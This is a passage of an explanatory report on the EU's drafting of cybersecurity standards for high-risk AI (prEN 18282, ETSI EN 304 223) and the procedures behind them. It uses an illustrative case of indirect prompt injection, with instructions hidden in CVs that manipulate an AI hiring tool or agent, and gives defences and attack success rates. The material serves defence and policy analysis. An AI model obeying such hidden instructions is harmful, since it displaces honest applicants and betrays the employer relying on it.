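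The Advisory Group could not advise on certification, because the Cybersecurity Act excludes it from the group's remit. The group wrote a section on "technical guidance on evaluation processes" instead of one on the agency's certification work, and explained the change in a footnote. A separate stakeholder group deals with certification. Consumer groups and academics therefore have no say, as members of the Advisory Group, over the only kind of ENISA document that could give a company a presumption of conformity.

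### What the 2026 proposals give ENISA to do

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act with a law under which ENISA would take part in standardisation and develop technical specifications. The Commission's *Cybersecurity package*, a set of questions and answers on the proposal, explains that ENISA would write specifications where no standards are available to meet legislative needs, particularly for certification schemes. ENISA would have to deliver a draft scheme within 12 months of a request. Certification would remain voluntary unless another law required it. AI is not singled out for a scheme, but the Commission could request one.

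If it did, ENISA could write a technical specification, the Commission could refer to it in the scheme, and a certificate under that scheme could give a presumption of conformity under Article 42(2). The specification would not be a European standard, but it would have much the same effect for a company with the certificate. Article 5 of the 2012 regulation requires the European standards organisations, but not ENISA, to encourage consumer and social groups to take part, so outside groups would depend on the consultations in the new law. They might be better off in one respect, because ENISA is an EU body and the European Ombudsman can examine its conduct directly.

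Industry associations are wary of ENISA competing with standards bodies. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), published in May, favours a role for ENISA as a "trusted EU coordination hub". BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) argues that the agency should complement standards organisations and not duplicate their work. The worry about duplication is reasonable, since Bezombes and colleagues had also warned against several sets of standards for the same property. But the proposal is aimed at cases where no standard exists, and the late cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI is one such case. The proposal was still under debate on 27 July, when BusinessEurope published its paper.

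The Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, which the Commission adopted on 7 July 2026, gives ENISA many tasks, but few concern standards. By the end of the year, the agency was to help write a blueprint for giving European organisations access to advanced AI for cyberdefence, set up a secure testing platform with the Commission's research centre, and launch a pilot campaign to fix weaknesses in critical open-source software. It was also to issue guidance on AI-powered attacks and add AI to its framework of cybersecurity skills. The plan does not ask ENISA to help write standards for the security of AI systems or to prepare an AI certification scheme.

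Most of the tasks it sets concern using AI to carry out or defend against attacks. Even the testing platform is meant to measure how well AI performs in cyberdefence, and the European Commission states that it is not for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act. A separate evaluation centre, planned for 2027, will examine the risks of these models but will not act as a conformity assessment body. JTC 21 therefore remains responsible for turning Article 15 into requirements that the hiring company can follow.

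## How a European AI security standard is drafted

JTC 21 drafted prEN 18282, a set of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, in response to Article 15(5). The letters "pr" mark it as a draft. If the national standards bodies adopt it, it will become EN 18282, and each of them will have to publish it unchanged as a national standard. The project began in October 2024, the public could comment in early summer 2026, and the document was still a draft in early December 2026.

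### The Commission's request

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and gave them until April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced that request with one that follows the Act's final text. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, and cybersecurity is the eighth.

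The part of the 2025 request on cybersecurity is only three sentences long. The standard must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5) and take due account of the security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. An early draft of the request, from May 2022, also asked for protection of "the underlying ICT infrastructure", which would include the servers the hiring tool runs on. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, a page on which the British standards body invited comments on the project, reproduces the passage. The 2025 request omits that phrase, which makes it easier for the drafters to justify leaving out conventional cybersecurity.

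Some of the general conditions may matter more than the three sentences. Where applicable, a standard must include testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria. It must also take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and which does not necessarily include experimental research. A promising new defence against hidden instructions in CVs could therefore stay out of the standard until it becomes accepted practice. Drafters also must not define a term in a way that contradicts the legislators' intent, so the Commission would have grounds to question the words "malicious third parties" in the draft's definition of cybersecurity.

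CEN and CENELEC's deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the new request. They must also report every three months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and social groups take part, though the Commission later told the Ombudsman that the interval was six months. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

### Who writes the text

After a request is made, somebody has to propose a work item and the national standards bodies have to approve it before a project can start. The proposal for this standard relied on the 2022 draft request and the March 2024 version of the Act. According to the German project record for CEN-CENELEC's draft, the project started on 2 October 2024, 17 months after the first request and about six months before the first deadline. Experts may well have discussed the subject earlier, but this was a late start for a standard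 that JTC 21's secretariat considers the first of its kind.

JTC 21 gave the job to its Working Group 5, which deals with cybersecurity. The experts in a working group propose wording, comment on each other's proposals and try to agree on a text. National standards bodies appoint many of them. Others come from organisations with partner or liaison status, which can join the discussion and submit comments but cannot vote. Smith counted 17 such organisations in JTC 21 in *prEN 18286*, a newsletter post about the quality-management draft. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. COBALT, an EU research project on cybersecurity certification, had also obtained liaison status by February 2026.

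Each national body follows this work through a mirror committee, a group of domestic experts who decide the country's comments and vote. For prEN 18282, the German committee is a working group on AI applications at DIN, and the British one is BSI's committee on artificial intelligence. In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national governments, JTC 21's secretariat asked the national bodies to make sure that comments "reflect national consensus". A software firm in Munich that thinks a test in the draft is too expensive, for example, can try to get its own expert into Working Group 5 or persuade the German committee to adopt its objection. The second option is slower, but an objection from Germany carries more weight than one from a single firm.

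JTC 21 works through comments in rounds. The committee circulates a draft, sometimes with an internal ballot, and an editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone unhappy with an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group discusses in a meeting. The standard on risk management drew more than 400 of these requests, which helps explain why drafting takes so long.

The working group aims for consensus, usually defined as in EN 45020, a standard on the vocabulary of standardisation: general agreement, with no sustained opposition to important points from any major interest. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a company cannot block a clause simply by refusing to agree, but the group has to consider its arguments and try to reconcile them with the others. The definition leaves open how much opposition counts as sustained and which interests count as major, so these decisions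 are largely up to the group's chair.

### The Commission's observers

In February 2026 the European Commission had seven officials registered in JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems, but they cannot vote and do not draft. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The Commission describes the other two as less active, including the official from its unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy. That is a little surprising for a security standard, although the AI Office has its own technical staff and can call on the Commission's research centre.

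The observers have more influence than their title suggests, because the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. They complained about the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the drafts, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission has not said which complaints applied to which drafts.

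The reviewers used a checklist agreed between the Commission and CEN-CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A clause telling the hiring company to test its tool "sufficiently" would fail this criterion, but one that named the attacks to try and the result needed to pass would probably meet it. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources, so the standard could hardly require the company to employ trained security staff.

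By November 2025, Working Group 5 had aligned its text with the other working groups and sent it to the Commission for a preview, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade union confederation ETUC publishes for people who want to follow JTC 21. In December, ETUC reported that the Commission had found a series of improvements the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity, and that the drafters were carrying out a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". They hoped to issue a new version before Christmas and settle the comments on it by the end of January, but the draft did not reach the public until May.

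Formally, the officials had only given advice. JTC 21 could perhaps have gone ahead with the old text, but it would have risked a refusal after all the votes. The Commission also announced in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, which gives it early influence over the text the public comments on. Outsiders can't easily check how it uses this influence, because the working documents are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called on the Commission to ensure more openness.

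### The missed deadlines

In May 2024, consultants at Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, presented plans to deliver the standards in early 2025 (Hilding and Fischer, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, 2024). That September, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then the new one in August. In a September 2025 presentation to governments, the secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026, but the Commission's decision set it at 31 August 2025.

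The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the standards, the time it takes to build consensus, and the many experts who were new to standards drafting. Commission officials attributed most of it to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because a committee can have many members but too few who understand both machine learning and how standards have to be written.

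The schedule explains much of the delay to the cybersecurity standard. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the public record of the project, lists 27 August 2025 as the date the draft was due to go to public enquiry, four days before the Commission's deadline for the finished standard. Even if Working Group 5 had kept to this schedule, it would have missed the deadline by many months. The Commission also bears some responsibility, because it issued the first request before the law was final and the second after the first deadline had passed.

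After this delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk rules start only once standards and other support tools were available. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council set fixed dates instead, citing the missing standards among their reasons.

### What CEN and CENELEC changed in October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC made two decisions to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025, they put on hold new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted a package of changes to the drafting procedure.

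It asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". Normally the whole working group negotiates the text, so this left much of the writing to fewer people, although the other experts could still object. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their announcement, so it is unclear whether the cybersecurity standard was one of them. That is less likely because Working Group 5 already had a complete draft by November.

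The package also allows CEN and CENELEC to skip the second of two votes. Ordinarily, national bodies vote at the end of the public enquiry and again, in a Formal Vote, on the text as revised after the comments. Now a standard that passes the first vote can go straight to publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in this case JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

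The shortcut affects anyone who sends a comment. Suppose a patients' group asks the drafters to add "or a person" to the note on cybersecurity risk, which mentions only harm to an organisation. Under the ordinary procedure, the working group would consider the request before the final vote. With the shortcut, the standard could appear without the change, and the Commission could cite it, before the group had considered the request. A national body that cares about a comment now has a reason to vote against the whole draft, since a negative vote is the surest way to get the first version revised. A measure meant to save time could therefore produce more negative votes.

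CEN-CENELEC called the measures "exceptional and temporary" and said it had consulted the Annex III organisations. Some experts in the working groups still expressed concern, and JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to take their concerns into account.

### The public enquiry and the national votes

JTC 21 submitted prEN 18282 to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. The draft went to standards bodies in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Britain and Türkiye. Anyone in a member country may comment through the national standards body without belonging to it, but the deadlines differ. The Finnish comment page, SFS's *prEN 18282* (2026), accepted comments from 10 May to 9 July. The Lithuanian enquiry ended on 14 July, and the German one, according to DIN (2026), on 15 July. The mirror committee then settles the national position, so it could reject the patients' group's proposal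 before anyone in Working Group 5 has read it.

It is hard to tell how many outsiders used this opportunity. The comment counters on the Lithuanian page and on the British page for BSI's *BS EN 18282* both show zero. They may leave out many comments, because BSI also accepts comments by email and mirror committee members can raise points in meetings. Still, the lack of comments on either page for a standard that may acquire legal force suggests that few people outside the usual participants knew about it.

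National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the quality-management draft, and the same period for prEN 18282 would have ended around 30 July. To pass, a draft needs votes in favour from enough members, and the countries they represent must account for enough of the population. These requirements prevent a few large countries from pushing a standard through against most of the others, and many small countries from pushing one through against Germany and France.

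Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the draft of EN 18286, the quality-management standard, on 14 October 2025, and the draft went to enquiry two weeks later. The national bodies rejected it in January. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that it failed both tests and drew 1,288 comments. Unanimous agreement in a working group evidently does not guarantee the support of the national bodies, perhaps because many more people read a draft once it reaches the mirror committees.

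The editor proposed answers to the comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider them. After a Commission review, the revised text went to a Formal Vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported in the spring. The first vote had been negative, so the shortcut did not apply, and the people who had commented got a second round that they might not have had after a positive vote. On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the first standard for high-risk AI to be cited there, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es. The hiring company can now follow the standard for its quality management, but not for the security of its tool.

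### Where the cybersecurity draft stands

JTC 21 met in Winterthur, Switzerland, from 6 to 9 October 2026, and at the end of the month CEN-CENELEC published a report on the meeting headlined "Final stretch before the publication of harmonized standards". But the public project records for prEN 18282 show no step after the enquiry and no vote result. Portail Qualité, the website of Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists it as under development, alongside EN 18286, which has been published.

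| Stage | Quality management (EN 18286) | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| End of comment period | 22 January 2026 | Mid-July 2026 in Germany and Lithuania |
| Vote at the enquiry | Negative | No result in the public records |
| Formal Vote | Spring 2026 | Needed unless the first vote was positive |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Still to come |

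The text appears to be changing. The scope description in the latest German record now explicitly excludes conventional cybersecurity, and it no longer includes the enquiry draft's promise of "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. The drafters may only have shortened the description, since the criteria could remain in the body of the standard. But if they have also weakened the criteria, the hiring company would again have to judge for itself how much protection is enough.

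CEN's record gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Such forecasts are rough: *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN's record for the quality-management standard, gave 31 January 2027, but that standard came out several months earlier. The quality-management standard took just under a year to go from the start of the enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in late April or early May 2027, about seven months before Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment tools. The Commission's request would have expired by then, so CEN and CENELEC would probably need an extension, which the Commission has in effect granted once before.

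The final assessment could still delay the standard. The Commission plans to have its own staff do it, using the same checklist as in February 2025. The earlier reviews should have removed the worst problems, but the drafters may have introduced new ones while addressing the comments. If the Commission rejects the finished standard, it will reconsider whether to write common specifications itself.

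## What the draft standard for high-risk AI asks for

The draft of prEN 18282 that JTC 21 sent to public enquiry in May 2026 is about 55 pages long, and the requirements take up pages 17 to 42. A free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, so anyone can see which steps a provider has to take and in what order. The requirements themselves appear only in the full draft, which the national standards bodies sell. For example, the headings show that a provider has to test its system against data poisoning, but not how many tests it must run or what result it needs.

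Two free sources give some idea of the missing text. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, an online event on 28 May, introduced the draft's key requirements. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, says its 383-page guide, the *AI Exchange*, shaped the draft. In *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), van der Veer, who founded the guide and is a co-editor in Working Group 5, told OWASP's board that the guide's security framework had gone into the standard. The guide may therefore resemble the requirements, but readers can't tell from it which of its measures remain after more than a year of redrafting.

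### From circumstances to documentation

Clause 5 provides a framework connecting threats, vulnerabilities and measures, and lists the outcomes a provider has to achieve. Under clause 6, the provider determines the "relevant circumstances" of its system, including where and how people will use it. CEN-CENELEC define circumstances as short-term conditions that shape a risk, and the environment as the long-term factors around the system. For the hiring tool, a permanent connection to a job portal would be part of the environment, and a recruitment drive that brings in ten times the usual number of CVs would be a circumstance.

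The provider also lists its assets, meaning the things worth protecting. Annex D, which sets out AI-specific assets in about two pages, is "normative", so it forms part of the requirements. Annexes A to C are only informative and contain explanations and examples, recommended organisational controls, and related standards. Company-wide information security management, which ENISA's gap study relied on heavily, is among the recommendations in Annex B.

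Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities (weaknesses in the system), and clause 8 covers threats that could exploit them. Under clause 9, the provider determines which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how much loss or disruption an incident would cause and how likely it is. A weakness that anyone could exploit but that does little damage may therefore rank below one that is unlikely to be exploited but would expose medical records.

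Clause 10, by far the longest, contains the measures against attacks. Clause 11 covers testing for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. It also covers red-team tests, in which testers behave like real attackers. One heading concerns assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions can change the result greatly, because a tester who has read the hiring tool's hidden instructions will usually find it easier to manipulate than one who sees only the rankings. Another heading, "life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events, perhaps a new version of the model, oblige the provider to test again.

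Finally, clause 12 requires providers to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, as well as the instructions for use. A provider that assesses its own product will rely on this record to show that it has followed the standard. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who leads Working Group 5, writes in her profile on StandICT.eu, the site of a fellowship programme for standards experts, that the content should help companies, including small ones, with "self-certification". She adds that there is "unfortunately" no simplified solution for small firms with high-risk systems. A five-person start-up would have to go through the same steps as a large software company.

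### Five threats and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 is the centre of the draft. It has a sub-clause for each of five classes of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Each sub-clause contains measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the threat, which makes 25 combinations of threat and type of measure.

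Legislators chose both lists when they wrote Article 15(5), and the original work proposal on BSI's website already contained them. Using them makes it easier for the European Commission to check that the standard covers every element of the law, but it also ties the main classification to what legislators had in mind by early 2024. Model flaws do not quite fit the grid, because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack, and clause 7 already deals with weaknesses.

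The draft formally defines some of the verbs. To "detect" is to identify an attack or an attempted one, for example by monitoring the system or looking for unusual data. Providers can do this both during training and in operation. To "control" is to limit the consequences over time so that the system can keep running "within acceptable risk levels". For example, a bank that finds an altered component in its speech-recognition model might keep its telephone line open while it replaces the component, but send callers with affected names to a human.

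Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It has no sub-headings for the five kinds of measure and takes up less than a page in CEN-CENELEC's German edition, compared with about two pages for data poisoning. No heading mentions prompt injection, although the drafters define both its direct and indirect forms. Prompt injection presumably belongs in 10.6, so the threat that most concerns the maker of the hiring tool may get the shortest treatment. The clause need not be weak, since it could refer back to the measures against model evasion, a term the drafters define broadly enough to include hidden instructions.

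### The four principles

The introduction lists four principles for interpreting and applying the standard. The first is that the standard applies to high-risk systems, but others can use it too. The second is that it complements other measures and does not replace requirements outside cybersecurity. The fourth is that no provider can eliminate every risk, so the aim is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art.

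The third principle gives providers the most freedom. AI security techniques are more mature for some systems than for others, so a provider can replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it can justify the change in its technical documentation.

This flexibility makes sense because ENISA's gap study found that research on several defences was too immature to standardise. A rigid list could force providers to use a method that doesn't work for their kind of model, or prevent them from using a better one that appeared after the standard was published.

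But the introduction doesn't explain what makes a technique unattainable. A defence might not exist for a certain model, or it might cost more than the provider wants to pay. Suppose the hiring company finds a filter that would catch most hidden instructions but double the cost of processing each CV. The company could call the filter unattainable, choose a cheaper one and write down its reasons. Authorities can ask to see those reasons, but the AI Act gives applicants no right to see the technical documentation.

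The principle may also extend the presumption of conformity to defences that no standards committee has examined, if a provider can use an alternative measure and still claim to follow the standard. A regulator could still challenge the provider's justification, but it would have to find the problem first. The effect depends largely on whether the clauses repeat the principle and set conditions for it, because the introduction to a standard does not normally contain requirements.

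### Why conventional security is left out

The draft leaves out conventional security because existing IT security standards and established practice already cover it. Repeating that material would lengthen the document and could create two sets of requirements for the same server.

The AI system and its infrastructure are harder to separate in practice. In a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk, the drafters acknowledge that threats can exploit weaknesses in the "supporting infrastructure" as well as in the AI system. The hiring company may therefore have to consider a badly protected server when it estimates its risks, but look outside the standard for ways to protect it.

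The introduction to the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, states that providers should use it together with the other harmonised standards for the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes these standards as "a dependency graph, not a checklist" and argues that following one in isolation is not enough. Yet prEN 18282 has no normative references, which would make other documents part of its requirements. A company could therefore meet every clause of the standard and still have poor password security, even though that would breach good practice and perhaps another law.

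### An illustrative example: hidden instructions in CVs

Suppose the maker of the hiring tool follows the draft's steps to deal with white text in applicants' files. The measures and numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from the draft.

The company starts with the circumstances. Anyone can upload a CV, and recruiters mostly look at the ranking, not the files. The assets include the model, its instructions, the stored CVs and the ranking. The vulnerability is that the model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text together and cannot reliably distinguish them. The threat is an indirect prompt injection by an applicant. The company considers such attempts fairly likely because they are free and need no technical skill. It then chooses measures of all five kinds.

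| Kind of measure | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Converts each CV to an image and reads back only the text a person could see |
| Detect | Compares the visible text with all the text in the file and flags differences |
| Respond | Holds a flagged CV until a recruiter has read it |
| Resolve | Corrects the fault that let the instructions through and ranks the affected applicants again |
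| Control | Scores each CV separately, so that one file cannot lower another applicant's score |

Next, the company tests the tool with 500 CVs that contain hidden instructions, some in tiny print that survives the conversion to an image. In 15 cases an unsuitable applicant still reaches the shortlist, an attack success rate of 3%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%.

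Whether the tool passes depends on the limit. If the company accepts a success rate of up to 5%, the tool passes, because the whole interval is below that. With a limit of 1% it fails, because the whole interval is above it. With a limit of 4%, the result is less clear, because the measured rate is below the limit but the true rate could well be above it. The tool passes if only the measured rate has to be under the limit, and fails if the whole interval does. With 1,500 attacks and 45 successes, the rate would still be 3%, but the upper end of the interval would fall to just under 4%. The tool would then pass under either rule, although it would be no more secure.

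The interval is also valid only if the 500 attacks resemble those the tool will face. If one of the 15 successful texts spreads on a careers forum, hundreds of applicants may copy it and push the success rate far above 3% until the company notices. The choice of test attacks can therefore matter as much as the limit.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply through the tool in a year and 200 of them hide instructions. At a rate of 3%, about six would succeed, or between four and ten given the interval around that rate. If the shortlists have a fixed length, each success takes an interview from a more suitable applicant. An employer might hardly notice six weak candidates among hundreds of interviews, and the six people they displaced would lose a chance at a job without learning why.

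A stricter filter can also flag honest applicants, because some of their CVs contain invisible text, for example from a badly made template. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,800 honest applicants, it would affect 98 people. That may be acceptable if a recruiter reads their files the same day, but not if the tool rejects them automatically. A company that lowered the success rate of attacks by rejecting every suspicious file could pass the security test while treating more people unfairly than the attackers did.

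### Who sets the limit

The limit could appear in two sections listed in the table of contents, "risk acceptance" in clause 9 and "acceptance criteria" in clause 11. In both public versions of the contents, the section on acceptance criteria shares a page with the one on red-team testing and the start of clause 12, which leaves little room for numerical limits for different kinds of system.

A single limit is unlikely to suit all high-risk AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's project description, the standard is not specific to any sector, and *Lost in Vagueness* reports that the Commission's research centre wants standards for the Act to consist mainly of a few requirements that apply across sectors. An attack success rate of 3% might be tolerable for a tool whose rankings a recruiter checks, but hardly for one that sets insulin doses.

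The decision about what risk is acceptable may fall partly under another standard. The draft prEN 18282 does not set up a separate system for managing risk, and the title of its section 9.3 links risk acceptance to the risk controls for the AI system as a whole. Those controls are covered by prEN 18228, which appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to ETUC, that draft contains methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. It covers effects on individuals, organisations, markets and society, and explicitly considers vulnerable people.

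A standard can specify a method and still let the provider choose the limit. The hiring company could choose 1%, 4% or 5% alone, or consult applicants' groups or its customers first. If it decides alone, it has a financial reason to prefer 5%, because it would pay for a stricter defence while applicants would bear most of the remaining harm. Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the limit themselves, but they would need to know enough about recruitment and attacks on recruitment tools to choose a sensible one.

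### Other choices that are not purely technical

The list of assets affects every later step, because the draft defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal or misuse an asset. Strictly speaking, an attempt to harm something that nobody has listed does not count as an attack. A company will readily list its model and its secret instructions, but it may not think to list an applicant's fair place in the ranking, which nobody inside the company owns. Annex D could settle this by listing the system's outputs as assets, or it could leave the decision to the provider.

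The drafters also define "exposure-restricted data" as data that pose an "unacceptable risk" if unauthorised people see them. Somebody has to decide when exposure becomes unacceptable. A company may see little harm in exposing a list of job applicants, but an applicant whose current employer sees it could lose their job.

The note mentions only harm to an organisation, but the drafters also define "risk" in general, in words taken from the AI Act, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without limiting who suffers it. In the example, a company that relied on the note might count only a few complaints from employers, but under the general definition it would also have to count the lost interviews.

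The difference comes from two traditions in standard-setting. Nannini and colleagues observe that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act's standard on quality management concerns risk to people outside it. They consider this a difference in accountability that an annex cannot fix. The cybersecurity draft takes much of its vocabulary from the first tradition but its legal purpose from the second. An engineer filling in a risk table may pay more attention to a note about organisations than to the broader aims in the introduction.

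How much a provider should monitor users is also a question of values. Some confidentiality attacks consist of thousands of harmless-looking questions, and a provider may recognise them only if it keeps detailed logs for weeks. In a hiring tool, the logs could show which candidates' files each recruiter opened, how long they spent on each and whom they rejected. An employer could use this information to supervise its recruiters, and a thief could learn who had applied. Logging only the number of questions from each account would be less intrusive but would miss some attacks.

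EU data protection law limits such logging whatever the standard requires. Within those limits, a security specialist can estimate how many more attacks an extra month of logs would reveal. That estimate doesn't settle whether the gain justifies watching the recruiters for another month, and recruiters may well disagree with their employer about that.

### Criticism of the draft

Experts have published little criticism of the draft. OWASP's list of contributors credits one person with a review of the AI Act standard in summer 2026 but doesn't include any findings. Nannini and colleagues published the most detailed public assessment in April 2026, based on the working documents from January. Those documents were confidential, so the paper describes only their general scope, and its analysis rests mostly on what Article 15 would logically require.

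The main criticism concerns AI agents. Nannini and colleagues write that the working documents did not reflect two important sources on attacks against agents, a systematic survey and an OWASP list of the ten main risks, which came too late for the drafting. They also cite a prediction by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

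They argue that a provider must use the software around the model to limit what an agent can do, and not just tell the model what to avoid. Many recruitment agents can schedule interviews and draft emails to applicants as well as rank CVs. If such an agent can also send the emails, hidden text in one CV might cause it to reject everyone else. An instruction never to do so would be weak protection, because the attack works by making the model ignore its instructions. It would be safer for the software to block each rejection until a recruiter approves it.

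This would limit the damage from an attack without making the ranking much harder to manipulate. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis which found that existing defences against prompt injection cannot combine high trustworthiness, high usefulness and fast responses. If that is right, providers have to trade these off against each other, and the standard will have to allow for that.

It is unclear how far the criticism applies to the May text. The working group had about four months to make changes, and the paper notes that the standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk, so the drafters had not ignored agents altogether. But no heading in the May draft mentions agents, their access to other software or their permissions. The text may still contain requirements on these points, perhaps in the short clause on generative models.

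## Other standards and frameworks for AI security

While JTC 21 finishes its cybersecurity standard, the maker of the hiring tool can work from several other documents. ETSI published a European standard on AI security in December 2025, ISO and IEC followed with an international one in October 2026, and the American standards agency NIST has two sets of guidelines in draft. They deal with much the same attacks, but none of them gives a company that follows it a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

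### A European standard with a British origin

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The government intended from the start to use the code as the basis for an ETSI standard, and it asked for views on this plan between May and August 2024. Of those who responded, 80% endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

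That April, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 core principles that expand into 72 "trackable" ones. National standards bodies do not have to adopt technical specifications, but ETSI then turned this one into a full European standard. The September draft, which Slovenia's standards body SIST (2026) reproduces, went to a combined public enquiry and vote, and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

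ETSI turned the British code into a European standard in just over ten months, whereas JTC 21 has spent more than two years on its cybersecurity draft. ETSI had the advantages of starting from a finished text and not having to satisfy the Commission's reviewers.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) hardly changed the wording of the voluntary code it was based on. Its definition of end-users still includes the explanation that the group exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on others.

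### Developers, operators and data custodians

EN 304 223 assigns duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. The maker of the hiring tool is a developer, and an employer that runs the tool on its own servers is a system operator. The employer's personnel department may be a data custodian because it decides who can see the CVs. A company can have more than one role.

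The AI Act puts the duty in Article 15 on the provider, who will usually be the developer. ETSI spreads responsibility more widely, which makes sense because an employer can undo much of the developer's work, for instance by connecting the tool to an email account with full permissions. ETSI also requires a developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell the operator, who must then tell the users. Recruiters would then know, for example, that hidden text in a CV can still fool the tool.

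The 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can claim to follow the standard without following any of the recommendations in the right-hand column below.

| Phase | Example of a "shall" provision | Example of a "should" provision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Build in ways for people to oversee the system |
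| Development | Test every system before release as part of a security assessment | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
| Deployment | Tell users where and how the system will use their data | Help users and "affected entities" during and after an incident |
| Maintenance | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of an attack |
| End of life | Delete data and configuration details securely | None |

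ETSI recommends but does not require several of the measures that cost money. An employer must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends reading them. The developer must test the hiring tool, but may use its own staff. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but they only "should" consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. Another provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, so a developer could hardly ignore the subject. But ETSI does not specify what share of attacks a system must withstand, so a developer whose system follows hidden instructions in 3% of tests cannot tell from the standard whether that is acceptable.

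EN 304 223 goes further on conventional security than JTC 21's draft does. It sets requirements for access control, separate development environments, software suppliers, incident plans and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The hiring company could sensibly use it for the servers and accounts around the tool, and JTC 21's draft for the model.

ETSI's TS 104 216 gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to the standard, and its guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to apply the standard. According to the law firm Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, the British government's guide was to serve as the basis for ETSI's.

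The standard is weakest in how it covers people whom an AI system judges, such as job applicants. They are probably not end-users, since ETSI reserves that term for employees and consumers who use an AI system. The other category that might cover them is "affected entities", which ETSI defines as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems or decisions" based on their output. A rejected applicant is directly affected, so on a literal reading they belong to neither group. The definition must be a mistake, because it nearly reverses the ordinary meaning of the term. The British code has the same wording, and ETSI's public enquiry did not change it. The practical effect is limited, but only because a single provision mentions affected entities, and that provision is a recommendation.

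### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

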